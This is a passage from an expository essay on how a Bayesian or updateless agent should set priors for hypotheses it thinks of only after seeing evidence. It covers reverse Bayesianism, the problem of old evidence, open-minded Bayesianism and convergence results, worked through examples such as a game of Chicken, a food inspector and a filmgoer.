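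The formulas satisfy reverse Bayesianism. The ratio between the probabilities of two known kinds is (n_i − α) / (n_j − α), and the appearance of a new kind doesn't change it. A rule for predicting novelty that Kuipers proposed in 1973 lacks this property. It adds λ/k to each count, where λ is a positive constant. If λ = 2 and one kind has been seen three times and another once, the ratio between them is (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2 when these are the only known kinds, and it rises to 2.2 when a third appears.

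Reverse Bayesianism still leaves a lot of freedom, as an example from Schipper's later note on confidence in the prior illustrates. An agent drawing from an urn gives red 1/2, blue 1/4 and "some new color" 1/4. It then draws a green ball, and Schipper offers this as one permissible revision:

| | Red | Blue | Green | Some new color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 1/2 | 1/4 | – | 1/4 |
| **After** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
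| **After, by De Morgan's rule** | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The last row, added here for comparison, assumes that the agent had drawn two red balls and one blue. Both revisions keep red twice as likely as blue, but De Morgan's rule gives green more than three times as much credence. Under that rule, the green ball counts as evidence of how common green is. In the other revision, the agent only divides the quarter it had already set aside.

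For a hindsight prior, Alice should likewise divide the credence she would have reserved, because counting the driver in front of her as a sample would use evidence from after time 0. If she had reserved 1/4 and divided it the same way, giving 1/16 to the crazy type, p(C) would be about 0.06 and, ignoring the types she still hasn't thought of, she would dare. If she had instead given the crazy type 3/16 and left 1/16 for the types she hasn't thought of, p(C) would be about 0.19 and she would swerve.

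Alice has two further reasons to be careful with these formulas. First, they apply when every draw happens under similar conditions, so that the order of the draws carries no information, and the other driver may not be a random draw from the drivers she has seen. Schipper adds that reverse Bayesianism can fail in strategic settings, because a player who is made aware of a new type by an opponent may also learn something about the types they already knew. Second, the formulas don't take into account what the new kind is like. If Alice counts a driver with an unfamiliar hat as a new kind, they give that driver the same chance as one who never swerves.

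### Counting hypotheses

The principle of indifference (equal credence for every hypothesis) does not use α or θ, but the resulting probabilities depend on how the agent lists its hypotheses. Listing crazy drivers by car color made them more probable. Alice could also make them less probable by listing ten variants of the normal predictor separately, such as cautious, greedy and vain drivers who would all respond to her policy in the same way.

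| Alice's list | p(C) | Value of always daring | What Alice does when dared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 normal, 1 crazy | 1/2 | −5 | swerves |
| 10 normal, 1 crazy | 1/11 | −0.91 | dares |
| 10 normal, 2 crazy | 1/6 | −1.67 | swerves |

None of these lists contains more information than the others about how often drivers refuse to swerve. An opponent who wanted Alice to back down could also exploit the principle by describing several kinds of crazy driver to her.

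Alice might try to fix the list by counting only differences in behavior. She has four policies, and a predictor could respond to each by swerving or daring, which makes sixteen patterns of response. If she gives each pattern 1/16, the predictor is as likely to dare as to swerve whatever she plans to do. Always daring is then worth −5, while daring only if the predictor swerves is worth −0.5. So she backs down when dared, but only because she has ignored everything she knew about predictors. She has given normal predictors, the only kind she had believed in, a probability of just 1/16.

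The principle of indifference can also change the old ratios for no good reason. Suppose Alice first divides normal predictors into cautious and greedy ones and gives each 1/2. If she then notices that the cautious ones can be old or young, reapplying the principle to the three resulting groups gives cautious 2/3 and greedy 1/3. But she has only distinguished two cases within one hypothesis, which is no reason to favor it over the other.

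### Simplicity

A principled way to favor some hypotheses over others is to give simpler ones more credence. In the most exact version of this rule, a hypothesis H gets a prior of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that this formally solves the problem of new hypotheses, because the prior already covers every reasonable hypothesis. An agent that thinks of a new one only has to look up the weight that hypothesis already had.

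This would be an ideal hindsight prior if Alice could calculate it. But no general procedure finds the shortest program, and its length depends on the programming language. Small differences in length matter because each extra bit halves the weight. If the crazy type takes 3 bits more to describe than the normal one, and these are the only two types, p(C) is 1/9 and Alice swerves. If it takes 4 bits more, p(C) is 1/17 and she dares. The crazy type might well take fewer bits than the normal one, since "always dare" is a very short program and a program that predicts Alice and chooses the best response is complicated. The prior would then put nearly all the probability on the crazy type.

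Favoring natural hypotheses, the alternative that Macé and colleagues mention, could help with the lists in the last section, because dividing by car color seems less natural than dividing by willingness to swerve. It would justify leaving some entries off a list, but not giving equal credence to the rest.

### Reasoning about where drivers come from

To follow Macé and colleagues' suggestion about evolutionary processes, Alice would take her prior credence in each process that could have produced the predictor and ask how often it turns out crazy drivers:

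p(C) = Σ p(process) × p(C | process).

Suppose (the figures are invented) she thinks there is a 20% chance that the predictor comes from a population where stubbornness paid off, so 30% of drivers there always dare, compared with only 2% elsewhere. Then p(C) is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076, and she dares. If she put that chance at 30%, p(C) would be 0.104 and she would swerve.

An evolutionary process could plausibly produce drivers who never back down. Macé and colleagues raise the possibility that evolution gave the predictor a preference for crashing, and cite a model of such a process by Abreu and Sethi. A simpler model shows why such drivers might persist. Imagine a population in which some drivers always dare and the rest always swerve, with Alice's payoffs and a payoff of −0.5 when both swerve. If a share x of drivers always dare, the average payoffs are

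always dare: −10x

always swerve: −x − 0.5(1 − x).

Drivers who always dare do better when they are rare, because nearly everyone gets out of their way, and worse when they are common, because they keep hitting each other. The two payoffs are equal when x is about 0.05, and if more successful drivers leave more descendants, the population will settle there. A p(C) of 0.05 would lead Alice to dare. But if the payoff for a crash was −4 instead of −10 while the drivers were evolving, x would settle at about 0.14 and she should swerve.

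This approach has advantages over counting types. Dividing crazy drivers by the color of their cars doesn't change how many there are, and Alice can use ordinary evidence, such as accident records from before the game, to help estimate the inputs. It also gives her a reason for her probability that she could defend to someone who started from a different one.

Its main weakness is that the processes need priors too. Alice could ask what produced the stubborn population, but eventually she will have to start from a credence that no process explains. She may also have overlooked the process that matters. Even a correct figure for drivers in general may be wrong for this driver, if stubborn drivers are more likely to enter games of Chicken.

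### Dividing the new hypothesis's share

Once an agent has decided how likely a newly discovered outcome is, it may still have to divide that probability among several new states. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, give a condition that uniquely determines this division. They use Karni and Vierø's model, in which a state specifies the outcome of every available act. Their condition, act independence, is that the outcomes of different acts are statistically independent. The probability of a state is then the product of the probabilities of the outcomes it specifies.

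Take the injured athlete from earlier, who thinks the painkiller equally likely to mean competing next month or next year and is sure that abstaining means next year. The athlete then discovers the possibility of never competing again, and puts its probability at 0.2 with the drug and 0.1 without it. Act independence and reverse Bayesianism together give

| With the drug | Without it | Probability |
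|---|---|---|
| next month | next year | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| next year | next year | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| never | next year | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| next month | never | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| next year | never | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| never | never | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The two old states, in the first two rows, stay equally likely, as reverse Bayesianism requires. Act independence divides the remaining 0.28 among the four new states. If the athlete instead discovers a new act, surgery, and gives it a 0.3 chance of success, each old state splits in two. Its probability of 0.5 becomes 0.15 for the state where surgery would succeed and 0.35 for the state where it would fail.

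The condition is reasonable when the acts are like separate experiments. Chakravarty and colleagues suggest that whether drilling for gas contaminates groundwater is likely to be independent of whether importing gas causes an explosion. They contrast this with the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, which both depend on how common the virus is. The athlete's case is closer to the HIV example. An injury bad enough to end a career with the drug might well end it without the drug too, so 0.02 is probably too low for the last row.

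When independence fails, the agent has to supply correlations as well. For a new act, an old state of probability p and a new outcome of probability δ together get

δp + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)p(1 − p)),

where ρ is the correlation between them. If surgery tends to succeed in the same bodies that respond well to the drug, with a correlation of 0.4, the state in which both work gets about 0.24 instead of 0.15. Old correlations are a problem too. Since act independence covers every pair of acts, an agent that already thought the outcomes of two old acts were linked can't adopt it and also keep its old ratios.

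Alice's policies are linked in this way. Always daring and daring only against a predictor who dares both lead to a crash if and only if the predictor is crazy. If p(C) is 0.05, there is a 0.05 chance that both policies would lead to a crash, but act independence would make it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The mistake wouldn't affect her choice, because the value of each policy depends only on its own chance of a crash. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that an agent who discovers a new outcome also learns its probability, but Alice learns only that a crash is possible, not how likely it is.

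## Hypotheses conceived after the evidence is in

Whichever method Alice uses to set p(C), she has already seen the predictor dare. Scientists are often in a similar position when they devise theories to explain facts they have known for years. Philosophers have argued for decades about how a fact can support a theory that someone thought of later. Several of their answers require an agent to work out what was plausible before it knew the fact, which Alice must also do.

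### The problem of old evidence

In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun, called its perihelion, shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had known this for more than half a century. Physicists found the explanation very persuasive. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argues that Bayesians can't account for this. On their view, evidence E confirms a theory T if P(T | E) is higher than P(T). But physicists in 1915 were already certain of E, so P(E) and P(E | T) were both 1, and

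P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T).

A little doubt about E does little to solve the problem. If T entails E, with P(E) = 0.99 and P(T) = 0.2, then becoming certain of E raises P(T) only to about 0.202. Glymour notes that Copernicus and Newton also argued from facts that astronomers already accepted, so the problem affects some of the most famous arguments in science.

The problem of new theories comes before the problem of old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, credit Earman's 1992 book with stressing the problem of new theories. Until someone thinks of a theory T, the agent has no P(T) for evidence to raise, so the question of whether old evidence confirms T can't come up. An agent building a hindsight prior faces both problems, because it has to add a hypothesis it had never considered and remove the effect of evidence it can't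 forget.

### Imagining the evidence away

One answer is to use the credence the agent would have had in the evidence E if it hadn't known that E was true. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) recounts how the philosopher Colin Howson defended a version of this and later changed his mind.

The idea works well for coins. If someone tosses a coin three times and gets two heads and a tail, they judge the result as evidence about the coin by how probable it was before the tosses. Glymour thinks the anomaly in Mercury's orbit is a harder case because no single event made physicists certain of it. Le Verrier calculated it in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890, but both relied on an approximation that might have produced the whole effect. In 1912, Doolittle got nearly the same figure as Newcomb by a method that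 didn't need the approximation. A physicist who wants to know what they would have believed before the evidence therefore has to choose a date at which to count the evidence as known.

Changing only the credence in E can also make the agent's credences incoherent. Suppose a physicist gives general relativity a credence of 0.7 and then pretends to have a credence of 0.5 in the anomaly. These credences are incoherent because the theory entails the anomaly and so can't be more probable than it. The physicist could instead restore all the credences they would have had at the earlier date, but Glymour saw no clear way to combine those with present ones. Glymour constructed a rule that avoids the incoherence, but doubted that scientists reason like this, since most haven't studied enough history to know what they would once have believed.

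These objections are weaker against a hindsight prior. An updateless agent already has a fixed date, time 0, for which it rebuilds all its credences together. It ranks policies by the hindsight prior alone, so it doesn't need to combine these credences with its present ones. It asks what it should have believed, so it doesn't need to know what it would in fact have believed.

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, raises a different objection. For a subjective Bayesian, probabilities are an agent's degrees of belief, so someone certain of E can't coherently assume that P(E) is below 1. That seems right if the probabilities are meant to describe what the agent believes now. But Alice uses her hindsight prior to rank policies, and she can do that without pretending to be unsure whether the predictor has dared.

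### Learning that the theory explains the evidence

Another answer is that physicists did learn something new in 1915, namely that general relativity entails the anomaly. Glymour discusses this suggestion, and Garber developed it in 1983. Standard Bayesianism has no room for such a discovery, because it gives every logical truth probability 1 from the start. Garber therefore treats "T entails E" as a separate sentence in which the agent can have a credence below 1. Learning that it is true then confirms T if

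P(T | E and "T entails E") > P(T | E).

Eells considers the general idea sound but, as Howson reports, finds it odd that the agent in Garber's version must be certain of some logical truths while doubting others of the same form. This happens because the agent can't break the sentence "T entails E" into its parts.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, relax Garber's assumptions. Their agent considers whether T satisfactorily explains E, and whether T's nearest competitor does. They show that if the agent's credences meet four conditions, learning that T satisfactorily explains E raises the agent's credence in T. This holds for any value of P(E), even if T doesn't entail E. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that this solution and a similar one by Sprenger are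 "either unsound or under-motivated".

Howson mainly objects that Garber's approach gets the physics wrong. Nearly all physicists, including Einstein, have thought that Mercury's motion itself supports general relativity, whereas Garber says a logical fact does. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, write that nobody considers any existing solution definitive. They propose that a hypothesis gains support when the agent becomes more confident that it is the only way to account for the evidence.

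All these proposals are about how confident the agent should be now, so using them to set a hindsight prior would be a mistake. In Garber's inequality, E appears on both sides. Discovering that general relativity entails the extra shift in Mercury's orbit makes physicists more confident in the theory because they already believe the shift occurs. Someone in 1800 who learned of the entailment without knowing whether the shift occurs would have had little reason to find the theory more likely. So the discovery should set P(E | T) to 1 in the hindsight prior and leave P(T) unchanged.

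This is an example of Kokotajlo's worry about separating logical insights from empirical evidence. An agent who realizes that general relativity entails the anomaly gains a purely logical insight, but the extra confidence it produces depends on having observed the anomaly. If the agent then tries to keep its insights and discard its evidence, it could easily keep that extra confidence too.

### Probabilities that never included the evidence

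Ur-priors, which describe how plausible an agent finds things before it has any evidence, avoid the problem more directly. A physicist can be certain of the anomaly and still have an ur-prior that gives it a low probability. In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys even says that Glymour's argument rests on an elementary error.

Howson's own answer is similar. He treats probability as a relation between a proposition and a stated body of information, somewhat as logical entailment is a relation between premises and a conclusion. Let C be everything relevant that physicists knew in 1915 apart from the anomaly. They can then compare general relativity with the classical theory using

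odds of T given E and C = odds of T given C × P(E | T and C) / P(E | not-T and C).

Astronomers had measured the unexplained shift as 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, and general relativity predicted 43. The top of the fraction is therefore about 1, while the bottom is tiny because the classical theory made a shift of that size extremely improbable. So the anomaly strongly confirms general relativity, regardless of when astronomers discovered it.

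The physicist still needs a prior, as Howson shows with an example. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and consider the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly the observed number of heads and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis gives the result probability 1, far more than the fair-coin hypothesis does, but nobody should believe it. Howson suggests basing priors on qualities such as simplicity and on expert opinion. He doesn't give general relativity an exact prior, because the evidence for it is so strong that any reasonable value leads to nearly the same conclusion. If the evidence were 10,000 times as probable given the theory as given its falsity, a prior of 0.01 would become 0.99 and a prior of 0.1 would become 0.999.

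An updateless agent can't be so vague about its prior. Strong evidence that the predictor is crazy makes the exact value of p(C) unimportant for what Alice should believe, but the policy she should follow still depends on whether p(C) was above or below 1/10, however strong the evidence is.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn combine adding the hypothesis and using the old evidence in a framework they call open-minded Bayesianism. Macé and colleagues took the word "open-minded" from it. Its main example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, that the kitchen takes the required precautions and each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, or that it doesn't and the chance is 20%. All five tests come back positive. Only then does she think of a third hypothesis, that her test strips were contaminated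 and would have been positive whatever she ordered.

In the "vocal" version of the framework, the inspector gives the catch-all a prior τ, which she leaves as a symbol. The probability of the evidence given the catch-all, x, is unknown. She then goes through three stages.

1. Before the tests, she divides the remaining 1 − τ between her two hypotheses, so each gets (1 − τ)/2.
2. After the tests, she conditionalizes. She can't calculate the probability of the evidence, because it includes the unknown term τx. But this term cancels when she compares her two hypotheses, and she finds a careless kitchen about 3.2 million times as likely as a careful one.
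3. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she splits τ into a prior for the new hypothesis and a smaller prior for what is left of the catch-all. She assigns these as if she had done so before the tests. Then she works out how probable the five positive results were on the new hypothesis and conditionalizes again.

If the strips are contaminated, five positives have probability 1, so the evidence that had seemed to show that the kitchen was careless now strongly supports contamination. The table gives her credences assuming that one of her listed hypotheses is true. In the third column, Wenmackers and Romeijn give all three hypotheses equal priors. The last column, added here, gives contamination a prior of 1 in 10,000.

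| | Probability of five positives | Two hypotheses | Three, equal priors | Three, contamination rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful kitchen** | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000003 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| **Careless kitchen** | 0.00032 | almost 1 | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| **Contaminated strips** | 1 | – | 0.9997 | 0.38 |

With equal priors, the inspector should be almost sure that her strips are to blame. If she thinks contamination is rare, she should still consider a careless kitchen more likely. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that she can't unlearn the test results, but suggest she could set the prior from base rates, such as how often strips of this kind are faulty.

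The "silent" version omits τ. The inspector states all her credences on the assumption that one of her listed hypotheses is true. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she decides directly how likely they are, given everything she has seen. If she chooses 0.9, she multiplies her other credences by 0.1. This is simpler, but Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that it gives her too much freedom, because nothing requires the 0.9 to reflect the test results. They recommend a hybrid in which she is silent most of the time and becomes vocal when she thinks of a new hypothesis.

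Only the vocal stage is directly useful to an updateless agent, because the agent needs a credence for time 0 and the silent version yields one for now. But *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) points out that it is unclear what it means, in the vocal stage, to take a definite prior out of an indefinite τ. If τ has a definite value that the inspector merely doesn't know, she can give her three hypotheses equal priors only if τ was above 1/3. If τ has no definite value, splitting it doesn't limit her choice of priors.

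Wenmackers and Romeijn also accept that their framework determines what the inspector should believe only on the assumption that the truth is on her list. An updateless agent that used the framework would rank policies on the same assumption.

### Counting the evidence once

The filmgoer, who gives thriller 0.6 and comedy 0.4, can illustrate the arithmetic with less extreme numbers. Suppose that on arriving at the cinema, the filmgoer sees people from an earlier screening of the film come out wiping their eyes. The filmgoer thinks this has a probability of 0.1 after a thriller and 0.3 after a comedy, where people might have cried with laughter. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives

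thriller: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

comedy: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Dividing by the total, 0.18, gives 1/3 for thriller and 2/3 for comedy. Then it occurs to the filmgoer that the film might be a drama, which would produce tears with probability 0.9. The filmgoer decides that drama should have had a prior of 0.10. Keeping the old ratio gives thriller 0.54 and comedy 0.36, and so

thriller: 0.54 × 0.1 = 0.054

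comedy: 0.36 × 0.3 = 0.108

drama: 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.090.

The total is now 0.252, and the posteriors are about 0.21, 0.43 and 0.36.

Using 0.36 as the prior would be a mistake because it would count the tears twice. The filmgoer, looking at a crowd of tearful people, naturally asks how likely a drama is, and 0.36 is a reasonable answer, but it already takes the tears into account.

| | Thriller | Comedy | Drama |
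|---|---|---|---|
| **Hindsight prior** | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| **Posterior** | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| **Mistaken prior** | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| **Posterior from the mistaken prior** | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

A filmgoer who trusts the 0.36 as a present credence can work backward from it to a prior, as Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest an agent might. The two old hypotheses together gave tears a probability of 0.18, and drama gives them 0.9, five times as much. The present odds on drama are about 5 to 9, so the odds before the tears were 1 to 9, a prior of 0.10. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that exactly one prior leads to a given posterior, provided the new hypothesis doesn't give the evidence probability zero. The method also fails when only the new hypothesis allows the evidence, as it does for an Alice who planned to always dare. Her posterior for the crazy type is then 1 whatever the prior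 was, so she can't recover the prior from it.

Getting the likelihoods right doesn't protect an agent from a hypothesis made up to fit the evidence. Sterkenburg and de Heide mention an objection, which they trace to Earman, that setting a prior in hindsight still counts the evidence twice, since the evidence prompted the hypothesis and presumably influenced its prior. They also show that such a hypothesis needs very little prior probability. Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives nine heads and a tail in ten tosses. The probability of that exact sequence was about 0.039. A new hypothesis that gives the sequence probability 1 needs a prior of only 1/200 to reach a posterior above 1/10.

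A prior of 1/200 is too high for the hypothesis that the observed sequence of ten tosses was inevitable. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, and before the tosses the agent had no reason to favor one inevitable sequence over another. Giving each a prior of 1/200 would make the total more than 5, when it can't exceed 1. If the agent instead sets aside 0.1 for all such hypotheses and divides it equally, the one that fits gets about 0.0001, and its posterior is below 0.003. An agent setting a hindsight prior can make the same check by asking which hypotheses it would have thought of if the evidence had been different, and whether it would have given them equally high priors.

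### When an old hypothesis can be true in a new way

Thriller and comedy were in the ratio 1 to 2 after the tears, and they stay in that ratio once the filmgoer has thought of drama (0.21 to 0.43). This is no accident. For any two hypotheses A and B,

P+(A | E) / P+(B | E) = P+(A) / P+(B) × P+(E | A) / P+(E | B).

Here the ratio of the priors is 3/2 and the ratio of the likelihoods is 1/3, so the ratio of the posteriors is 1/2. Thinking of drama doesn't change the first two ratios. So if the old likelihoods stand, it makes no difference whether the agent applies reverse Bayesianism to its credences from before the evidence or to its present ones.

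The likelihoods might not stand, though. Suppose that the newcomer is the bittersweet comedy, which also has a 0.9 chance of ending in tears. The filmgoer had been thinking only of farces. In the framework of Wenmackers and Romeijn, "comedy" is now a composite hypothesis, whose likelihood is an average over the different ways it can be true, weighted by how probable each is given that the film is a comedy. If the filmgoer splits comedy's 0.4 into 0.3 for farce and 0.1 for bittersweet comedy, its likelihood rises from 0.3 to

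(0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.4 = 0.45.

The ratio of the priors is still 3 to 2, but the ratio drops to 1 to 3 after the tears. The filmgoer might instead decide that bittersweet comedies are an extra reason to expect a comedy and give them the 0.10 that went to drama before, which would change both ratios.

| | Thriller to comedy in the prior | Thriller to comedy after the tears |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the new idea** | 3 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
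| **Drama gets 0.10** | 3 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| **Bittersweet comedy gets part of comedy's 0.4** | 3 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| **Bittersweet comedy gets an extra 0.10** | 1.2 to 1 | 1 to 3.7 |

Sam's surprise party, like the case in the third row, changed a likelihood but not the prior ratio. If an agent in such a case kept its present ratios and used the corrected likelihoods to work back to a prior, it would change prior ratios that had been right.

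A new hypothesis can change how an agent should describe her evidence. The food inspector assumed that her tests were perfect, so she took her evidence to be that five dishes were infected. Once she suspects that the test strips are faulty, she can say only that five dishes appeared to be infected, as Wenmackers and Romeijn point out. She has to restate her evidence this way before she can remove it from her prior. If she removed only the positive results and kept her belief that the dishes were infected, her hindsight prior would still include a conclusion she had drawn from the tests.

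### Double counting in an updateless agent

An agent that has counted evidence twice can recover by updating on further evidence. Suppose the filmgoer next hears laughter from inside, and gives laughter a probability of 0.1 if the film is a thriller, 0.9 if it is a comedy and 0.05 if it is a drama. The mistaken credence of 0.74 in drama then drops to about 0.18. The correct credence would be 0.04, so some error remains, but more evidence would reduce it further.

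An updateless agent uses its prior for every decision, so the mistake persists. The agent also has to weigh the branches in which the evidence never occurred, and double counting makes it underestimate their probability. The correct hindsight prior gives tears a probability of 0.252, but the mistaken one gives 0.44 because the filmgoer has put too much weight on the hypothesis that best predicts them.

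Suppose a reliable predictor offers a deal like Omega's. If people come out in tears, it asks the filmgoer for $10. If they come out dry-eyed, it pays $5, but only to a filmgoer who would have handed over the $10. Before the filmgoer thinks of drama, paying is worth 0.82 × $5 − 0.18 × $10 = $2.30. The two ways of adding drama then give

correct prior: 0.748 × $5 − 0.252 × $10 = $1.22

mistaken prior: 0.56 × $5 − 0.44 × $10 = −$1.60.

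Thinking of drama should raise the filmgoer's probability of tears and so make the deal less attractive, but the filmgoer should still pay. Double counting leads the filmgoer to refuse, but it makes no difference to a filmgoer who updates, because that filmgoer has seen the tears and refuses either way.

In Alice's game, double counting makes Alice act just like an agent that updates, even though she still chooses the policy that is best by her prior. Suppose she planned always to dare, but uses her present credence in the crazy type, which is 1, as p(C). Always daring then seems to be worth −10, so she swerves, however rare crazy predictors are.

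## Whether adding hypotheses in hindsight still leads to the truth

The filmgoer who counted the tears twice could recover because later evidence reduced the error. Bayesians often defend the free choice of priors by arguing that enough evidence will likewise correct a poor starting point. This is a theorem for an agent with a fixed list of hypotheses that includes the truth, but it can fail for an agent that keeps adding hypotheses and giving them priors in hindsight.

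### The classical guarantee

Suppose a coin is fair and an agent gives "the coin is fair" a prior of 0.2. Whatever its other hypotheses are, the probability it gives to any sequence E of heads and tails satisfies

P(E) ≥ 0.2 × H*(E),

where H* is the true hypothesis. Such a prior holds a "grain of the truth". P(E) is also the product of the agent's predictions for the successive tosses, so these predictions can never fall behind the true ones by more than a factor of 5 in total. An agent that kept giving heads a probability of 0.9 would gain a factor of 1.8 on each head and lose a factor of 5 on each tail. On average it would shrink to 0.6 times its previous standing with every toss, and it would use up its allowance after about four. So the errors have to die out.

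Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 the general result that if the true hypothesis has a positive prior, then with probability one the agent's probabilities for all future events converge on the true ones. "With probability one" allows for exceptional sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. Sterkenburg and de Heide call this convergence strong merger. In what they call weak merger, only the predictions for the next outcome have to converge. Neither requires the agent to identify the true hypothesis, since a false one might make the same predictions from some point on.

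An open-minded agent may start without the truth among its hypotheses, but one hopes that it converges to the truth after adding it. It does if the number of new hypotheses is finite, because after the last one the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. But an agent that has found the truth doesn't know that it can stop adding hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide concede that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the old ones fit badly, but they set this aside and ask what happens if the additions never end.

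### Hypotheses made to fit

After ten tosses of a fair coin, someone proposes that exactly this sequence was bound to occur. The new hypothesis gives the ten tosses probability 1, whereas the fair-coin hypothesis gives them 1/1024. If the agent decides that the new hypothesis should have had a prior of 0.01, its posterior is

0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/1024) ≈ 0.91.

Statisticians have worried about such hypotheses for a long time. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, quotes G. A. Barnard's 1972 review of a book by Ian Hacking. Hacking had proposed rejecting a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported. Barnard replied that there is always such a rival, that things had to turn out as they did. Lew answers that likelihoods can only compare hypotheses within one statistical model, such as different biases of a coin, and that "it had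 to happen" isn't one of these. This doesn't much help an agent who must decide what to do when someone enlarges the model.

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), gives a more useful answer. Like the inevitable sequences discussed earlier, this "Sure Thing" hypothesis (a name MacKay credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes) has to share its prior with all the others of its kind. If the 0.01 covers all 1,024 sequences equally, the one that fits has a posterior of

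(0.01/1024) / (0.01/1024 + 0.99/1024) = 0.01.

If the outcome was fixed in advance, the ten tosses show which sequence it was fixed to be, but they don't make it any more likely that the outcome was fixed.

### Where the proof breaks

The framework of Wenmackers and Romeijn, which takes the prior of each new hypothesis out of a catch-all, doesn't require the agent to divide the prior like this. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that an agent using the framework may fail to achieve even weak merger after someone has formulated the true hypothesis. The failure is clear in the "silent" version, where the agent can give a new hypothesis any present credence. Suppose a coin lands tails 10% of the time, and every so often the agent gives 0.2 to a new hypothesis on which the next toss is certain to be tails. The agent's probability for tails jumps to 0.28 each time.

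The hybrid version looks safer because the catch-all limits how much prior all the newcomers can have between them. Here the proof is a counterexample with these assumptions:

- The catch-all has a definite prior, and each newcomer takes half of what is left.
- Newcomers never stop arriving. Each gives everything observed so far probability 1, and its prediction for the next toss is wrong by at least some fixed amount.
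- Between arrivals, every hypothesis on the list stays well short of certainty about each toss, so its likelihood keeps falling.
- The gaps between arrivals are long enough.

Suppose the agent gives the fair coin a prior of 0.98 and the catch-all 0.02. After every ten tosses, someone proposes a new hypothesis: the tosses so far had to come out as they did, the next one will land heads with probability 0.9, and the coin is fair from then on. Each new hypothesis has half the prior of the one before, but it gains a factor of more than 500 by fitting ten more tosses perfectly.

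| Tosses so far | Newcomer's prior | Newcomer's posterior | Agent's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.005 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.0025 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

The right answer in the last column is always 0.5, and the agent never reaches it. Earman worried that later theories would get too little probability from a shrinking reserve, but Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is that these theories get too much.

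This is odd, because the fair coin keeps its prior of 0.98 throughout. Each hindsight prior holds a very large grain of the truth, which was all the classical theorem asked for. But the theorem is about an agent that uses the same prior from the first toss onward. The open-minded agent makes each prediction with the hypotheses it has at the time, so the function that needs to hold a grain of the truth is the product of the predictions it actually made:

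P∞(E) = P₀(toss 1) × P₁(toss 2 | toss 1) × P₂(toss 3 | tosses 1 and 2) × …

where P₀, P₁ and so on are the agent's successive priors. This is the step that fails. If tosses 11, 21, 31, 41 and 51 all land tails, the agent gave the first of these tails about 0.13 and the others about 0.10, when it should have given each 0.5. Its product is then less than a thousandth of the fair coin's, and there is no limit to how far it can fall. The hindsight priors don't register this loss. They include hypotheses that fit the past perfectly, but those hypotheses weren't on the list when the agent had to predict.

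By the theorem, the prior that contains every hypothesis anyone ever proposes converges with probability one, but the sequence that actually occurs can be one of the exceptions, because people made up the hypotheses to fit it. A different sequence would have produced different hypotheses and a different set of exceptions. Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore look for a guarantee that covers the whole process. They assume a fixed rule, unknown to the agent, that determines which hypotheses come up after each possible sequence and what weight they get. They acknowledge that this assumption fits poorly with the idea of discovery as a creative process.

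### No credit for the past

Their repair is to stop new hypotheses from profiting from old data. In a preliminary version, the agent has a limited reserve of *posterior* probability for all future newcomers, plus a cap on how much any one of them can get. This works, but they find it artificial. In the version they prefer, the agent still takes each prior from the catch-all, but it treats the new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did:

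H_new(E) = P∞(E), where E is everything observed so far.

The idea comes from online learning, where a program combines the forecasts of experts who sometimes abstain. The new hypothesis counts as having abstained until someone thought of it, so at that moment its posterior equals its prior.

In the coin example, the agent gave the first ten tosses probability 1/1024, so the made-to-fit hypothesis is assigned the same probability for them and its posterior stays at 0.01. The agent's probabilities for heads on tosses 11, 21 and 31 are then 0.504, 0.502 and 0.501. Adding a hypothesis with posterior p multiplies the weights of the existing hypotheses by 1 − p. All the added hypotheses share a reserve of 0.02, so the product of these factors never drops below 0.98, and P∞ therefore keeps a grain of the truth.

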